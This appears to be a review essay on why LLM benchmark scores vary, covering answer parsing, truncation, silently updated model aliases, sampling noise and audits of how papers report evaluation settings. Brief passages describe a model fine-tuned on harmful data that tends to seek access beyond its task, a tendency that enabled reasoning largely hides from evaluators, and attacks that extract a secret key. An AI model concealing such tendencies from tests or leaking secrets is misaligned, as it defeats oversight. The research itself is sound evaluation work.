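| Gemma-3 27B, answers from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | down 2.1 |

Qwen-3 32B nearly always wrote the requested words, and the program nearly always found them. It lost its 24 points because the text after those words did not match the reference. For example, under an exact-match rule, "Final answer: B) Mercury" fails if the reference is "B". Counting only parsing failures would have missed almost all of these errors. Llama-3 70B, by contrast, often left out the requested line on mathematics.

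A large error does not necessarily change the ranking much. On tasks where the answer comes from a passage, most models in the study lost 20 to 30 points, so Gemma-3 27B dropped only two places. On multiple-choice questions, some models lost 20 points and others lost none, so Gemma-3 4B climbed six places even though its score barely changed.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues were proposing a replacement for pattern matching, and a more forgiving pattern might have recovered many of Qwen's answers. But the technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which shares some authors with their paper, describes the same reversal on MMLU, where pattern matching put Gemma-3-27B ahead of Qwen-3-32B and human graders put it behind.

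### Asking a second model

A second model can act as an extractor or a judge. An extractor receives the question and the response and returns only the chosen answer, which a program then compares with the reference. A judge also receives the reference and determines whether the response agrees with it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes an extractor in which a program tries five patterns in order, then sends the question and response to GPT-4o mini with a limit of four output tokens. If the model returns a letter, the program uses it. Otherwise, the program uses the result from the patterns.

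Jo and colleagues propose a variant in which the tested model extracts its own answer. They give it the question and its own reasoning again, followed by "Answer:". This raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 82.1% with the best rule to 87.1%, and ranked the three Qwen3 models by size, as one would expect. That ranking doesn't prove the method right. Better evidence is that human readers, judging 300 responses on which the two methods disagreed, sided with the model's extracted answer far more often.

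Judge models can also fail badly. Jo and colleagues had several models mark the same Qwen3-32B answers to trivia questions, using one published judge prompt. The score was 3.1% with Qwen3-32B as the judge, 93.9% with R1-Llama-8B, and between 47% and 50% with three other judges. A sample marked by hand showed that Qwen3-32B had marked correct answers as incorrect, while R1-Llama-8B leaned towards marking answers correct. A publication that reports only that a language model marked the answers omits which model it was, and that can matter as much as the extraction pattern.

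*BERT-as-a-Judge* tests a small model that is cheaper to run than a large judge and is trained only to decide whether an answer matches a reference. The small model agreed with a large judge on 97.7% of multiple-choice responses, compared with 88.8% for pattern matching. For answers taken from a passage, the figures were 89.2% and 73.0%. The same large judge labelled the small model's training data, which probably inflates its agreement scores somewhat.

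### Responses that run out of room

No extraction rule can find an answer that the model never reached because the token limit cut the response off. This is *truncation*.

Suppose a model would answer 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 items correctly with no limit on response length. The limit cuts off 100 of its responses, which are all scored as wrong. Harder questions tend to get longer responses, so suppose only 60 of those 100 would have been correct. The model's score falls from 90% to 84%. A second model that writes shorter responses has none cut off and still scores 87%, so it now leads by 3 points instead of trailing by 3.

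A reader who knows the truncation rate can estimate how much truncation lowered the score. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) multiplies that rate by the difference in success rate between finished and truncated responses, and flags any result where the product reaches 4 points. In the example, the model got 840 of its 900 finished responses right, or 93.3%, and none of the 100 truncated ones. The estimated loss is therefore 0.10 × 93.3, or 9.3 points. The true loss was 6 points, because the truncated questions were harder than the rest.

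Truncated responses are sometimes marked correct. In Verma's run with a 256-token limit, 680 responses were marked correct but only 538 finished, so at least 142 truncated responses got credit, presumably because the answer appeared before the cutoff. With the model's reasoning mode on, the same limit left no room for an answer, and accuracy was 8.4%.

In *CleanScore* (2026), an audit of benchmark scores, the first token limit cut off 25.3% of OLMo-2-7B's responses and 11.3% of Phi-3-mini's. OLMo scored 72.0% and Phi 82.0%. With a higher limit, they scored 86.5% and 87.5%, so the gap shrank from 10 points to 1.

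Current models have much higher output limits but also write much more. When *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding performance, raised Qwen3.8-27B's limit from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens, the model's score rose by 3.2 points to 70.0%. GPT-5.6-Terra never reached the 128,000-token limit in 500 attempts, so the lower limit put only Qwen3.8-27B at a disadvantage.

Raising the token limit does not always let a model finish its response. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) doubled the limit for a small reasoning model from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and most of the responses that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second. Jo and colleagues found that 2.8% to 6.8% of responses had not finished reasoning at 4,096 tokens, mainly because the model was repeating itself. Marking a response wrong seems fair if the model was stuck in a loop.

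### How much of the format effect is parsing

Prompt format can change a score by changing how well the model answers or only by changing whether the scoring program can read the answer. Mehta's study of five prompt wrappers found a correlation of 0.825 between accuracy and the share of readable answers across 140 combinations of model, task and wrapper. After allowing for differences between models, tasks and wrappers, a 10-point fall in the share of readable answers went with a fall of about 8 points in accuracy. In the most extreme case, Phi-4 with the JSON wrapper, the program could read 2.8% of the answers and accuracy was 0.7%.

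Accuracy and the share of readable answers are correlated partly because an unreadable answer counts as wrong, so accuracy can never exceed that share. The correlation is consistent with the view that parsing accounts for most of the format effect, but it cannot show what the unreadable answers would have scored if they had been parsed.

Scoring the same responses under a different rule shows how much the extraction method affects the result. Karmakar and Chatterjee did this after finding a fault in their own scoring program. Their five main models averaged 79.6% on ARC-Challenge when the prompt did not ask for written reasoning and 14.2% when it did, although guessing would give about 25%. The program required the response, or its last line, to begin with the right letter, and these responses began with words like "The" or "Let". A broader pattern applied to the same text gave 75.5%, so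 extraction accounts for about 61 points of the apparent 65-point drop. The parsing bug in the 2024 pilot was the same kind of fault but had a much smaller effect.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, turns this into a general procedure that produces four scores. The first comes from applying the benchmark's own rule to the original responses, and the second from applying a common pattern to them. The third comes from applying that pattern to responses from a standardised prompt, and the fourth from having a judge score those responses. The change from the second score to the third isolates the effect of generation, and the other two changes isolate the effect of scoring.

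Instructions about answer format can affect a model's accuracy as well as how easily its answers are parsed. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told models to reply with only the final answer, average accuracy on GSM8K was 43.1%, compared with 73.6% when the models could reason first and then give the answer in the same form. The stricter instruction kept the models from writing out the reasoning that helped them get the answer right.

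### Measurement error or a fault of the model

In *EuroLLM-22B*, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues argue that a model should not lose marks for a right answer in the wrong format, at least on tests of knowledge, mathematics or reading. They accept that following a format is a useful ability, but think it should not distort the measurement of other abilities. They would measure it mainly with instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval, and would not penalise small differences such as bold type in other tests.

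There is a good case for strict scoring when software will read the output, since a program that expects JSON may stop working if it gets anything else, however sound the content. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, argues that strict scoring is the right measure for such uses and that lenient scoring measures something different. Pall scored 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, first by string matching and then with a judge. String matching could mark a model wrong for writing "19,000 crore" where the reference had "Rs. 19,000 crore". The judge overturned 93.9% of the errors recorded for the model that ranked last under string matching, a version of DeepSeek-R1. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.27, which for 12 models is indistinguishable from no relationship. The models also had different token limits, so format may not explain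 all of the disagreement.

I would first look at what the prompt asked for.

Karmakar and Chatterjee's prompt told models to give the letter "on the last line", and a last line reading "The correct answer is B" follows that instruction. The scoring rule included a requirement that the prompt had not mentioned, so the failure was the evaluator's. Mehta's JSON wrapper, by contrast, explicitly ruled out Markdown, and 85.3% of Phi-4's responses to it began with a Markdown code marker. Those responses failed to follow instructions, but that does not show whether Phi-4 knew the answers.

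It would help readers if papers published the share of unreadable answers alongside the accuracy. Dropping those answers from the total is less safe because they may belong to harder questions, in which case the accuracy would be inflated. In *GVS5H*, Qwen3.8-27B scored 71.8% when only the attempts in which it produced code were counted, and 70.0% when it was given more room to finish.

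## Model version, reasoning mode and serving conditions

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI served in March with those it served in June. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, reports that they found large differences in how the same model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and that OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the model. Those models are long out of date, but M in the notation S(M, B, c) can still change while the name in the results table stays the same. An update need not affect every test, though. Facchini also cites a 2025 study in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent answers on 18 biases in managerial decisions.

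### What a model name can stand for

Some model names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, identify a single snapshot, while an *alias*, such as gpt-5, points to whichever snapshot the provider currently chooses. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of deepseek-chat, an alias that has worked without interruption since May 2024. DeepSeek's release notes list ten releases under this alias over nineteen months, so an undated score for "deepseek-chat" could come from any of them.

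A model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or whether the provider can redirect it to another model. Anthropic's model names have not included dates since Claude 4.6, but each refers to a fixed snapshot. Google's gemini-3.7-flash has a version number, but according to Facchini, Google has sent requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash since 8 October 2026.

A fixed snapshot can still be run in different ways. Companies that host other developers' models may save money by storing each weight with fewer bits (*quantization*), which can change the output. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI states the precision it uses. It serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4 format, while Groq does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same model. By default, Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that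 OpenAI's own service does not have, which could easily change a harmful-response rate. Providers can also put hidden instructions (a *system prompt*) before the user's text or pass some requests to a different model.

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on how much of this they disclose.

| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Offer dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 of 9 |
| Publish quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
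| Document a name that customers can fix to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| List which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| Name the exact snapshot behind a safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| State which snapshot the chatbot is running | 0 of 7 |
| Let outsiders confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's model report for GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without matching either name to a dated snapshot. Anthropic is the only developer that names the snapshot, though not for every result. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, some of which had no safeguards.

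One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence. The scorecard measures only disclosure, so it cannot show how often models change while keeping the same name, or how much those changes affect scores. The standard in the last row of the table is demanding but possible to meet. The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a fingerprint computed from its contents, so an evaluator can check later that the fingerprint is the same.

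### The same name at a later date

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provides a striking recent example of a changed score. The study tested how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of mania or are drawn to conspiracy theories. Another model, Kimi K2, simulated the user for 20 turns. Graders marked each ChatGPT reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

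Kirgis and colleagues tested gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with mid-August results for the same 14 opening prompts from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark by their co-author Sam Paech. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the balance had reversed. GPT-5 graded the conversations both times. Two human graders, who marked only the October conversations, found about 2.6 times as much helpful behaviour as harmful. The matching endpoint for GPT-4o gave roughly the same results on both dates, which makes it unlikely that a change in the test caused the reversal.

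Kirgis and colleagues conclude that behaviour can change "despite the model, product, interface and version remaining the same", but their evidence does not show that the version stayed the same. OpenAI states in its documentation that gpt-5-chat-latest "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT", so it is an alias, and the simplest explanation for the change is that OpenAI pointed it at a new snapshot. The result is good evidence that a safety score for an alias can be badly out of date within two months, but it does not show whether a fixed snapshot's behaviour stays the same.

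Capability scores also change over time. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, repeatedly tested OpenAI's models over 18 months on predicting an electronic property of materials from their chemical formulas. The error differed from its average by up to 9% for GPT-4, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. They trace the GPT-4o figure to a change in the endpoint on 20 November 2024, but give no specific cause for the smaller figures, which may be partly chance.

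### The API and the chatbot

Evaluators usually test a model through its API, which lets software send it prompts. Most people use a chatbot instead, and the two can perform differently under the same model name. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* compares them for seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families on nine benchmarks, with five runs each between March and May 2026. The API and the chatbot received each question within seconds of each other. Every question went into a fresh chat with memory off. Web search was also off, except on Gemini, where the prompt told the model not to use it.

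All seven systems scored lower in the chatbot than through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points, with an average gap of 3.4. The chatbots were also slightly less consistent, with two runs giving the same mark on a question 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API. The largest gap was on a sycophancy test, where Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API. The test checks whether a model sides with the writer both in a real account of a dispute and in a version with the moral roles reversed.

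The API and chatbot rankings of the seven systems agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but lost by 90.8% to 93.9% in the chatbot. Some such reversals are weak evidence, because the test used 200 BBQ questions and a 1.3-point lead is a difference of fewer than three questions. The rankings agreed much more closely where the systems' scores were far apart, with a correlation of 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%.

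The study tried to make the API imitate the chatbot by using system prompts that other people had published for five of the systems. The average absolute gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature made no significant difference either. The cause is unknown. The chatbot and the API may have been running different snapshots, but outsiders cannot check this.

No fixed correction turns an API score into a chatbot score. In Kirgis and colleagues' October test, GPT-4o behaved much better in the chatbot, with a harmful-behaviour score of 7.4 compared with 12.7 through the API. GPT-5 scored 2.3 in the chatbot and 2.0 through the API, a difference well within the margin of error.

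### Reasoning mode and reasoning budget

Users or operators of a reasoning model can often turn off its written reasoning or limit it to a certain number of tokens, called the *reasoning budget*. The model's name usually stays the same whichever setting is used.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how much this can matter for safety. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. Each copy then answered questions about whether it would take resources or access beyond what its task needed, and declining counted as the aligned answer. The table shows how many percentage points the share of aligned answers fell, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

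| Harmful share of training data | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

The two columns describe the same weights. An evaluator who tested the 75% copy with reasoning on would have detected no change, while a customer who switched reasoning off to save money would have got a considerably worse model. On medical questions outside the training data, the same copy gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off. The length of the reasoning mattered less than its presence, since a few hundred tokens were enough to hide most of the change.

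These numbers show that a safety score is ambiguous unless the reasoning setting is reported, and Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. They don't estimate how reasoning affects the safety of an ordinary commercial model, because Kaplan used a small model that had been deliberately damaged.

Changing the reasoning budget of a model that already reasons can have a much smaller effect. The API and chatbot study tested four commercial models with different reasoning budgets on two benchmarks, and accuracy changed significantly in only one of the eight cases, by 2.2 points for GPT 5.4. But both benchmarks are easy for these models, so extra reasoning had little room to improve accuracy.

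### Temperature, random seed and hardware

The *random seed* is the number that starts the random draws a model uses to pick its tokens. With the same seed and hardware, a run should in principle repeat exactly. The *top-p* setting restricts each draw to the most probable tokens, as many as it takes for their probabilities to add up to p.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured these effects on nine open reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. One of their tests was AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems worth 3.3 points each. One model's score could vary by up to 15 points between seeds. Even when averaged over seeds, scores changed by up to 15 points as temperature varied between 0 and 1, and by up to 8 points as top-p varied.

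Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters with different graphics processors and got AIME'24 scores up to 8 points apart. Some of that gap is probably chance. The standard deviation between seeds was around 6 points for models like these, so an average over ten seeds, their usual number for this test, has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Even on identical machines, the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by more than 4 points.

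Noise this large can make a model appear to have improved when it has not. The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests for three small models they trained further from a version of DeepSeek-R1. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran all four models under one configuration with ten seeds, the original averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 and the Open-RS models averaged between 28.9% and 31.3%, which is not a significant improvement. They recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small.

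Newer evidence suggests that temperature matters less for strong models on easy tests. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* made eight comparisons of temperature and top-p settings on four commercial models and found no significant change in accuracy in any of them. Some current models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, do not accept a temperature setting. For a small model on a 30-problem test, however, the temperature and the number of runs can change the score by more than the difference between two models.

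### Telling a changed model from noise

Suppose a model refuses 91% of the requests in a 200-question safety test in January and 88% in June, under the same name and settings. To find out whether the model has changed, the evaluator needs to know how much the score varies when nothing has changed. The evaluator can measure this by running the test twice on the same day and counting the questions whose marks differ.

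Let d be the share of questions whose marks differ, and n the number of questions. If the model is unchanged, a mark is as likely to switch in one direction as in the other, so the difference between the two scores averages zero and has a standard error of

√(d/n)

A change between dates is significant at the usual 5% level if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. The API runs in the 2026 comparison agreed on 96.9% of marks, so d was 3.1%. With 200 questions, that makes the standard error 1.2 points and the threshold 2.4 points. For the chatbots, d was 5.2%, which makes the threshold 3.2 points. The fall from 91% to 88% would therefore be significant through the API but could be noise in the chatbot. Averaging k runs on each date divides the standard error by √k.

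Because both dates use the same questions, this formula gives a smaller error than the one for sampling questions, but the conclusion applies only to those questions. Two runs give a rough estimate of d, because 3.1% of 200 questions is only about six. Several runs would give a better estimate.

A test can also be too small to detect a change. Kaplan calculates that the smallest change a test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 are needed to reach significance and 0.84 to keep the result above that threshold 80% of the time. In Kaplan's study, this minimum was 11 to 23 points for a set of 35 harmful requests. A model could therefore become much less safe and still show "no significant change" on a test of that size.

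Repeats on a single day don't capture slower variation. Kaplan got readings up to about 3 points apart from one unmodified model on different servers. Facchini found that GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for startup founders from elite universities halved within five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17 standard deviations of the amount invested. Facchini treats this as instability in the model rather than a sign of an update, because the preference had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Spreading the repeats over several days and servers before comparing them with results from the later date is safer.

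In Facchini's main test, a fixed snapshot, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, decided how much to invest in a startup, first in September 2025 and again in September 2026. Only the founder's name and university varied. Each round had 5,400 calls with identical prompts, and a repeat round five weeks later measured ordinary variation. The preference for elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations over the year and was 0.38 in the repeat round. The preference for French over White American names fell from 0.30 to zero and was 0.07 in the repeat round.

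A joint test of all nine effects in the audit found a significant change over the year (p = 0.005). No single effect changed significantly under the stricter analysis, which treats the 36 founder names as the independent units and corrects for testing nine effects. So the bias pattern probably changed, but the data do not establish which parts. The cause could be new weights, a new filter or a change in the servers. The 2025 records lack the model name that the API returned with each response, which leaves some doubt about which model Facchini tested that year.

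In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used a dated GPT-4o snapshot as the judge of an agent that adapts its strategy to the judge's verdicts. The study measured how far habits learned on one kind of task carried over to another. Eight runs in May 2026 averaged 1.18 on this measure, and eight runs in June all gave exactly zero. Chance cannot explain the difference, and Liu inferred that OpenAI had silently updated the model, but ruling out chance does not prove that the model changed.

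The evidence for an update is weak. Both batches went through an intermediary service, and when Liu repeated the test on 27 June through a different one, the effect returned, at 1.25 over five runs. For an update to explain this, OpenAI would have had to change the snapshot and change it back within weeks. Eight results of exactly zero look more like a fault in the intermediary or in Liu's code, and Liu discarded another set of zeros for GPT-4o as a data error. Running an open model with fixed weights through the same code on both dates would help catch faults in the code, though not in the intermediary.

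## What audits of research papers find

An audit of research papers counts how many of them report each setting. The result depends heavily on what the auditor accepts as reporting.

### When a setting counts as reported

A setting is *reported* if a reader can determine its value from the publication, its supplements, or a fixed version of the materials they refer to, without guessing or asking the authors. It is *partly reported* if the publication narrows down the value but does not determine it. Most disagreements between auditors come from a few hard cases.

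Some settings appear only in released code. They count as reported if the publication identifies the exact version of the code, for instance by its commit (a saved state with its own identifier), and the code shows which values produced the published score. A link to a repository that its owners keep editing is only partial reporting, because the values may have changed since the run. For *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) read each paper together with its repository. The repository's front page had more detail about the evaluation than the paper did for two benchmarks and less for another, so an auditor who reads only the paper or only the repository will miss settings.

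Readers can determine a value from the phrase "default settings" only if the publication also names the software and its version, and the defaults of that version are documented. The four libraries that Epoch AI compared have default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1, so the phrase alone does not identify the temperature. Moghadasi and Ghaderi count "greedy decoding", another name for a temperature of zero, as partial reporting because it does not specify the token limit or the number of attempts.

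Naming a harness without its version is also only partial reporting. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reports whose scores on SWE-bench Verified were about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The scores came from different scaffolds, and the maintainers of the official scaffold had since moved its version tag, so even the version was hard to recover. Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept only a digest (a fingerprint computed from the contents) for the software environment an agent works in, because a tag such as "latest" may point to different contents a year later.

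A paraphrased prompt, such as "we asked the model to classify each report", describes the task but doesn't give the prompt's wording or format. Changing only the character that separates few-shot examples moved Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by 18 points, and no paraphrase would mention that character. A printed template with gaps for the questions counts as reporting the prompt, because the reader can fill the gaps. In *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) likewise check separately whether a paper describes its prompts and whether it prints them word for word, and they accept templates.

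If a paper never mentions tools, the model probably had none, and most readers would assume so. Tool use still counts as unreported under the definition above, because the reader has to guess. But a statement that the interface offers no temperature setting counts as reporting the temperature, since that is all anyone could report.

### The Frontier Lag audit

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is the largest audit so far. It mainly measures how far the models in published studies trail the best models available at the time, but it also records which settings the papers disclose. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, they included 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. The audit focuses on medicine, law,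 coding, education and scientific reasoning, but many of the papers come from other fields.

The audit used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to code the title and abstract of every paper, and the full text of the 4,766 papers (25.7%) with a retrievable, machine-readable PDF. The model checked the full texts for an evaluation date and six settings: prompting strategy, reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tool use, scaffolding and the use of several agents together. A setting counted only where it applied, so a paper about a model without a reasoning mode did not have to mention one.

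| Disclosed in the full text | Share of papers to which it applies |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Reasoning mode | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| Evaluation date | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) |
| Tool use | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting among the six | 1.18% (36 of 3,052) |

The last row covers fewer papers because Gringras and Salahshoor left out 1,710 whose model they could not match to a list of applicable settings.

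In the 1.18% figure, silence about tools counts as non-disclosure, so a paper that gave a tool-capable model an ordinary multiple-choice test and never mentioned tools fails, even if it reported everything else. Papers like this probably explain much of why the figure is so low. But the six settings leave out the token limit, the random seed, the choice of few-shot examples and the judge model, and a paper can get credit for reporting its prompting strategy without printing its prompt. The share of papers that report the whole evaluation configuration, as defined at the start, must therefore be even lower.

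The share of papers with full disclosure rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 0.95% in 2024, 1.20% in 2025 and 3.00% in 2026. The rise is encouraging, particularly because newer models have more settings to disclose. But only 36 papers in total had full disclosure, so each yearly figure rests on a small number of such papers, and the 2026 figure covers only a few months. Disclosure of the evaluation date showed no trend.

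Disclosure varied more between fields than between years. About 28% of medical papers gave an evaluation date, compared with 5% of coding papers. None of the 705 education papers or 84 law papers disclosed every applicable setting, while 2.42% of coding papers did.

The missing test dates made the audit's main result uncertain. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far tested models trailed the best one available at the time of the test. Where a paper gave no date, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap was then 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. It was 3.83 points with an assumed delay of a year between testing and publication, and 14.84 points with no delay.

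Many papers do not even identify the model. In 1,897 of the papers used for that result, the abstract gave the main model only as "ChatGPT", with no version. A search of the full text of 563 of these with DeepSeek found an identifiable OpenAI model in only 189, about a third.

To check part of the automated coding, Gringras and Salahshoor each coded a sample of papers without seeing the other's answers, then compared results on the 177 papers that both had included. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.89 for a paper's field but 0.68 for its main model, below the minimum of 0.80 they had set in advance. Disagreement about the main model also affects the settings, because the main model determines which of them apply. This check covered information from the abstracts, and they describe no similar check of the settings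 that DeepSeek found in the full texts. The closest evidence is a study they cite, in which GPT-4o and o1 coded objective items from a reporting checklist in 159 medical papers with 85.9% to 100% accuracy.

### Software engineering and security papers

Korn and colleagues read 286 papers from three leading software engineering conferences, published from 2022 to mid-2025. They used language models to help select the papers but extracted the data by hand. They found the model's name in 92.31% of the papers and its exact version in 16.43%. An exact version had to be a dated or numbered snapshot, so "gpt-3.5" did not count. They also surveyed reviewers for these conferences, and 82% of the 89 respondents they analysed called the exact version essential.

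Of the papers audited, 69.93% reported at least one configuration parameter, but this is a lenient criterion. Temperature appeared 131 times, so at most 131 papers, fewer than half, reported it. The output token limit appeared only 33 times, although a low limit can halve a score.

Of the papers, 46.5% mention refining or tuning their prompts. Some of the other 53.5% may have had no tuning to report, because the researchers used the first prompt they wrote. Readers cannot tell these papers from ones where researchers tried twenty prompts and kept the best, which is a serious gap if the score is supposed to show how much effort went into elicitation.

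*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security, published in 2023 and 2024 at eight security and software engineering conferences, for nine common faults. One fault, "model ambiguity", means that the paper does not identify the model precisely enough for someone else to use the same one. For example, it might omit the snapshot or commit, or an open model's quantization level. This fault was the most common of the nine. It was present throughout 73.6% of the papers and in part of another 12.5%, and none of these papers acknowledged it.

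Evertz and colleagues also tested how much results can change between snapshots of the same model. They rebuilt a published hate-speech detector whose paper had identified the model only as GPT-4. The detector caught 82.05% of hateful posts with the snapshot gpt-4-0613 and 41.03% with gpt-4-0125-preview. In a second experiment, they tried 1,000 attacks on each of two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo to make it reveal a secret key. One snapshot revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts and the next in 16.11%. These models are old, but the audited papers used models of this kind.

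### Medical papers

Medical researchers have had a checklist for reporting these settings, MI-CLEAR-LLM, since September 2024. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) drew on it and a second checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, to review 246 radiology studies published between November 2022 and December 2024. All of the studies named the model, but only 27.6% gave its exact version and 35.8% the date of access. Full prompts appeared in 41.1% of the studies, counting supplements, and example prompts in another 32.9%. The number of attempts per question appeared in 22.8%. The share of studies that reported temperature and other sampling settings is given as 16.7% in the abstract and 13.8% in the text.

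The share of studies reporting full prompts fell from 51.6% among those published before TRIPOD-LLM came out on 25 July 2024 to 30.3% among those published after. No other reporting item changed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence against checklists, because most studies published in the following five months were probably written before their authors could have seen TRIPOD-LLM.

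An earlier audit by Ko and colleagues (2025), which Gringras and Salahshoor summarise, applied the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist to 159 studies published in top medical journals between November 2022 and June 2024. Of these studies, 96.9% reported the model version, 50.9% the query date, 49.1% the exact prompt and 15.1% how randomness was handled. Only 6.3% reported whether the model had access to the web.

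Two reviews of narrower topics also found that studies reported prompts more often than other details. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) covers 137 studies, of which 67.9% shared all their prompts and 39.4% gave the query date. Only one described any stage of testing or developing its prompts. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (2026) covers 31 studies of cancer treatment decisions. Of these, 23 gave enough detail to reproduce the prompts, but only three fully reported parameters such as temperature.

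### The pilot audit of agent benchmarks

Moghadasi and Ghaderi designed their audit around agents, which have more settings to report. They scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older static ones, including GSM8K and MMLU. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to five fields: the benchmark's version and subset, the harness, the inference settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66.

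The agent papers averaged lower than the other papers because they scored lower on the benchmark's version and subset (0.56 against 1.00), the cost, which none of them disclosed (0 against 0.50), and the breakdown of failures (0.31 against 0.62). They scored slightly higher on inference settings (0.56 against 0.50). The harness field applies only to the agent papers, and leaving it out would lower their average slightly, to 0.36. None of the eight identified its software environment by a digest.

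One person did all the scoring, and the rules were sometimes hard to apply. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both state the decoding method and that each task got one attempt, and both omit the evaluation date and the software that ran the open models. Yet SWE-bench got 0.5 for inference settings and AgentBench got 1. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the AgentBench score borderline, and changing it to 0.5 would lower the agent average by only about 0.01. Twelve well-known papers also cannot show what is typical, and papers that introduce a benchmark may differ from later papers that report results on it.

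### Which figures can be compared

The audits differ in what they read and in what they accept as reporting.

| Audit | Sample | Source read | Coding | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | Five main fields and others, 2022–2026; 4,766 full texts | PDF of the paper | Language model | Setting disclosed, where applicable |
| Korn and colleagues | Software engineering, 2022–2025; 286 papers | Paper | By hand, mostly one person per paper | Dated or numbered snapshot; prompt word for word |
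| Evertz and colleagues | Security, 2023–2024; 72 papers | Paper | By hand, two people per paper | Exact model identifiable, including quantization |
| Suh and colleagues | Radiology, 2022–2024; 246 papers | Paper and supplement | By hand, three people per paper | Exact version; full prompt |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Benchmark papers; 12 papers | Paper and repository | By hand, one person | Graded 0, 0.5 or 1 |

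The software engineering and security audits can be compared on how often papers give the exact model version, because they cover similar periods, share three conferences, and both required more than a product name. Korn and colleagues found the exact version in 16.43% of software engineering papers. In the security audit, at most 10 of the 72 papers (13.9%) were free of model ambiguity. Radiology papers did somewhat better on a similar test, at 27.6%. The 96.9% reported by Ko and colleagues is not comparable. It is close to the share of papers in the other audits that name a model at all, so Ko and colleagues probably accepted "GPT-4" as a version.

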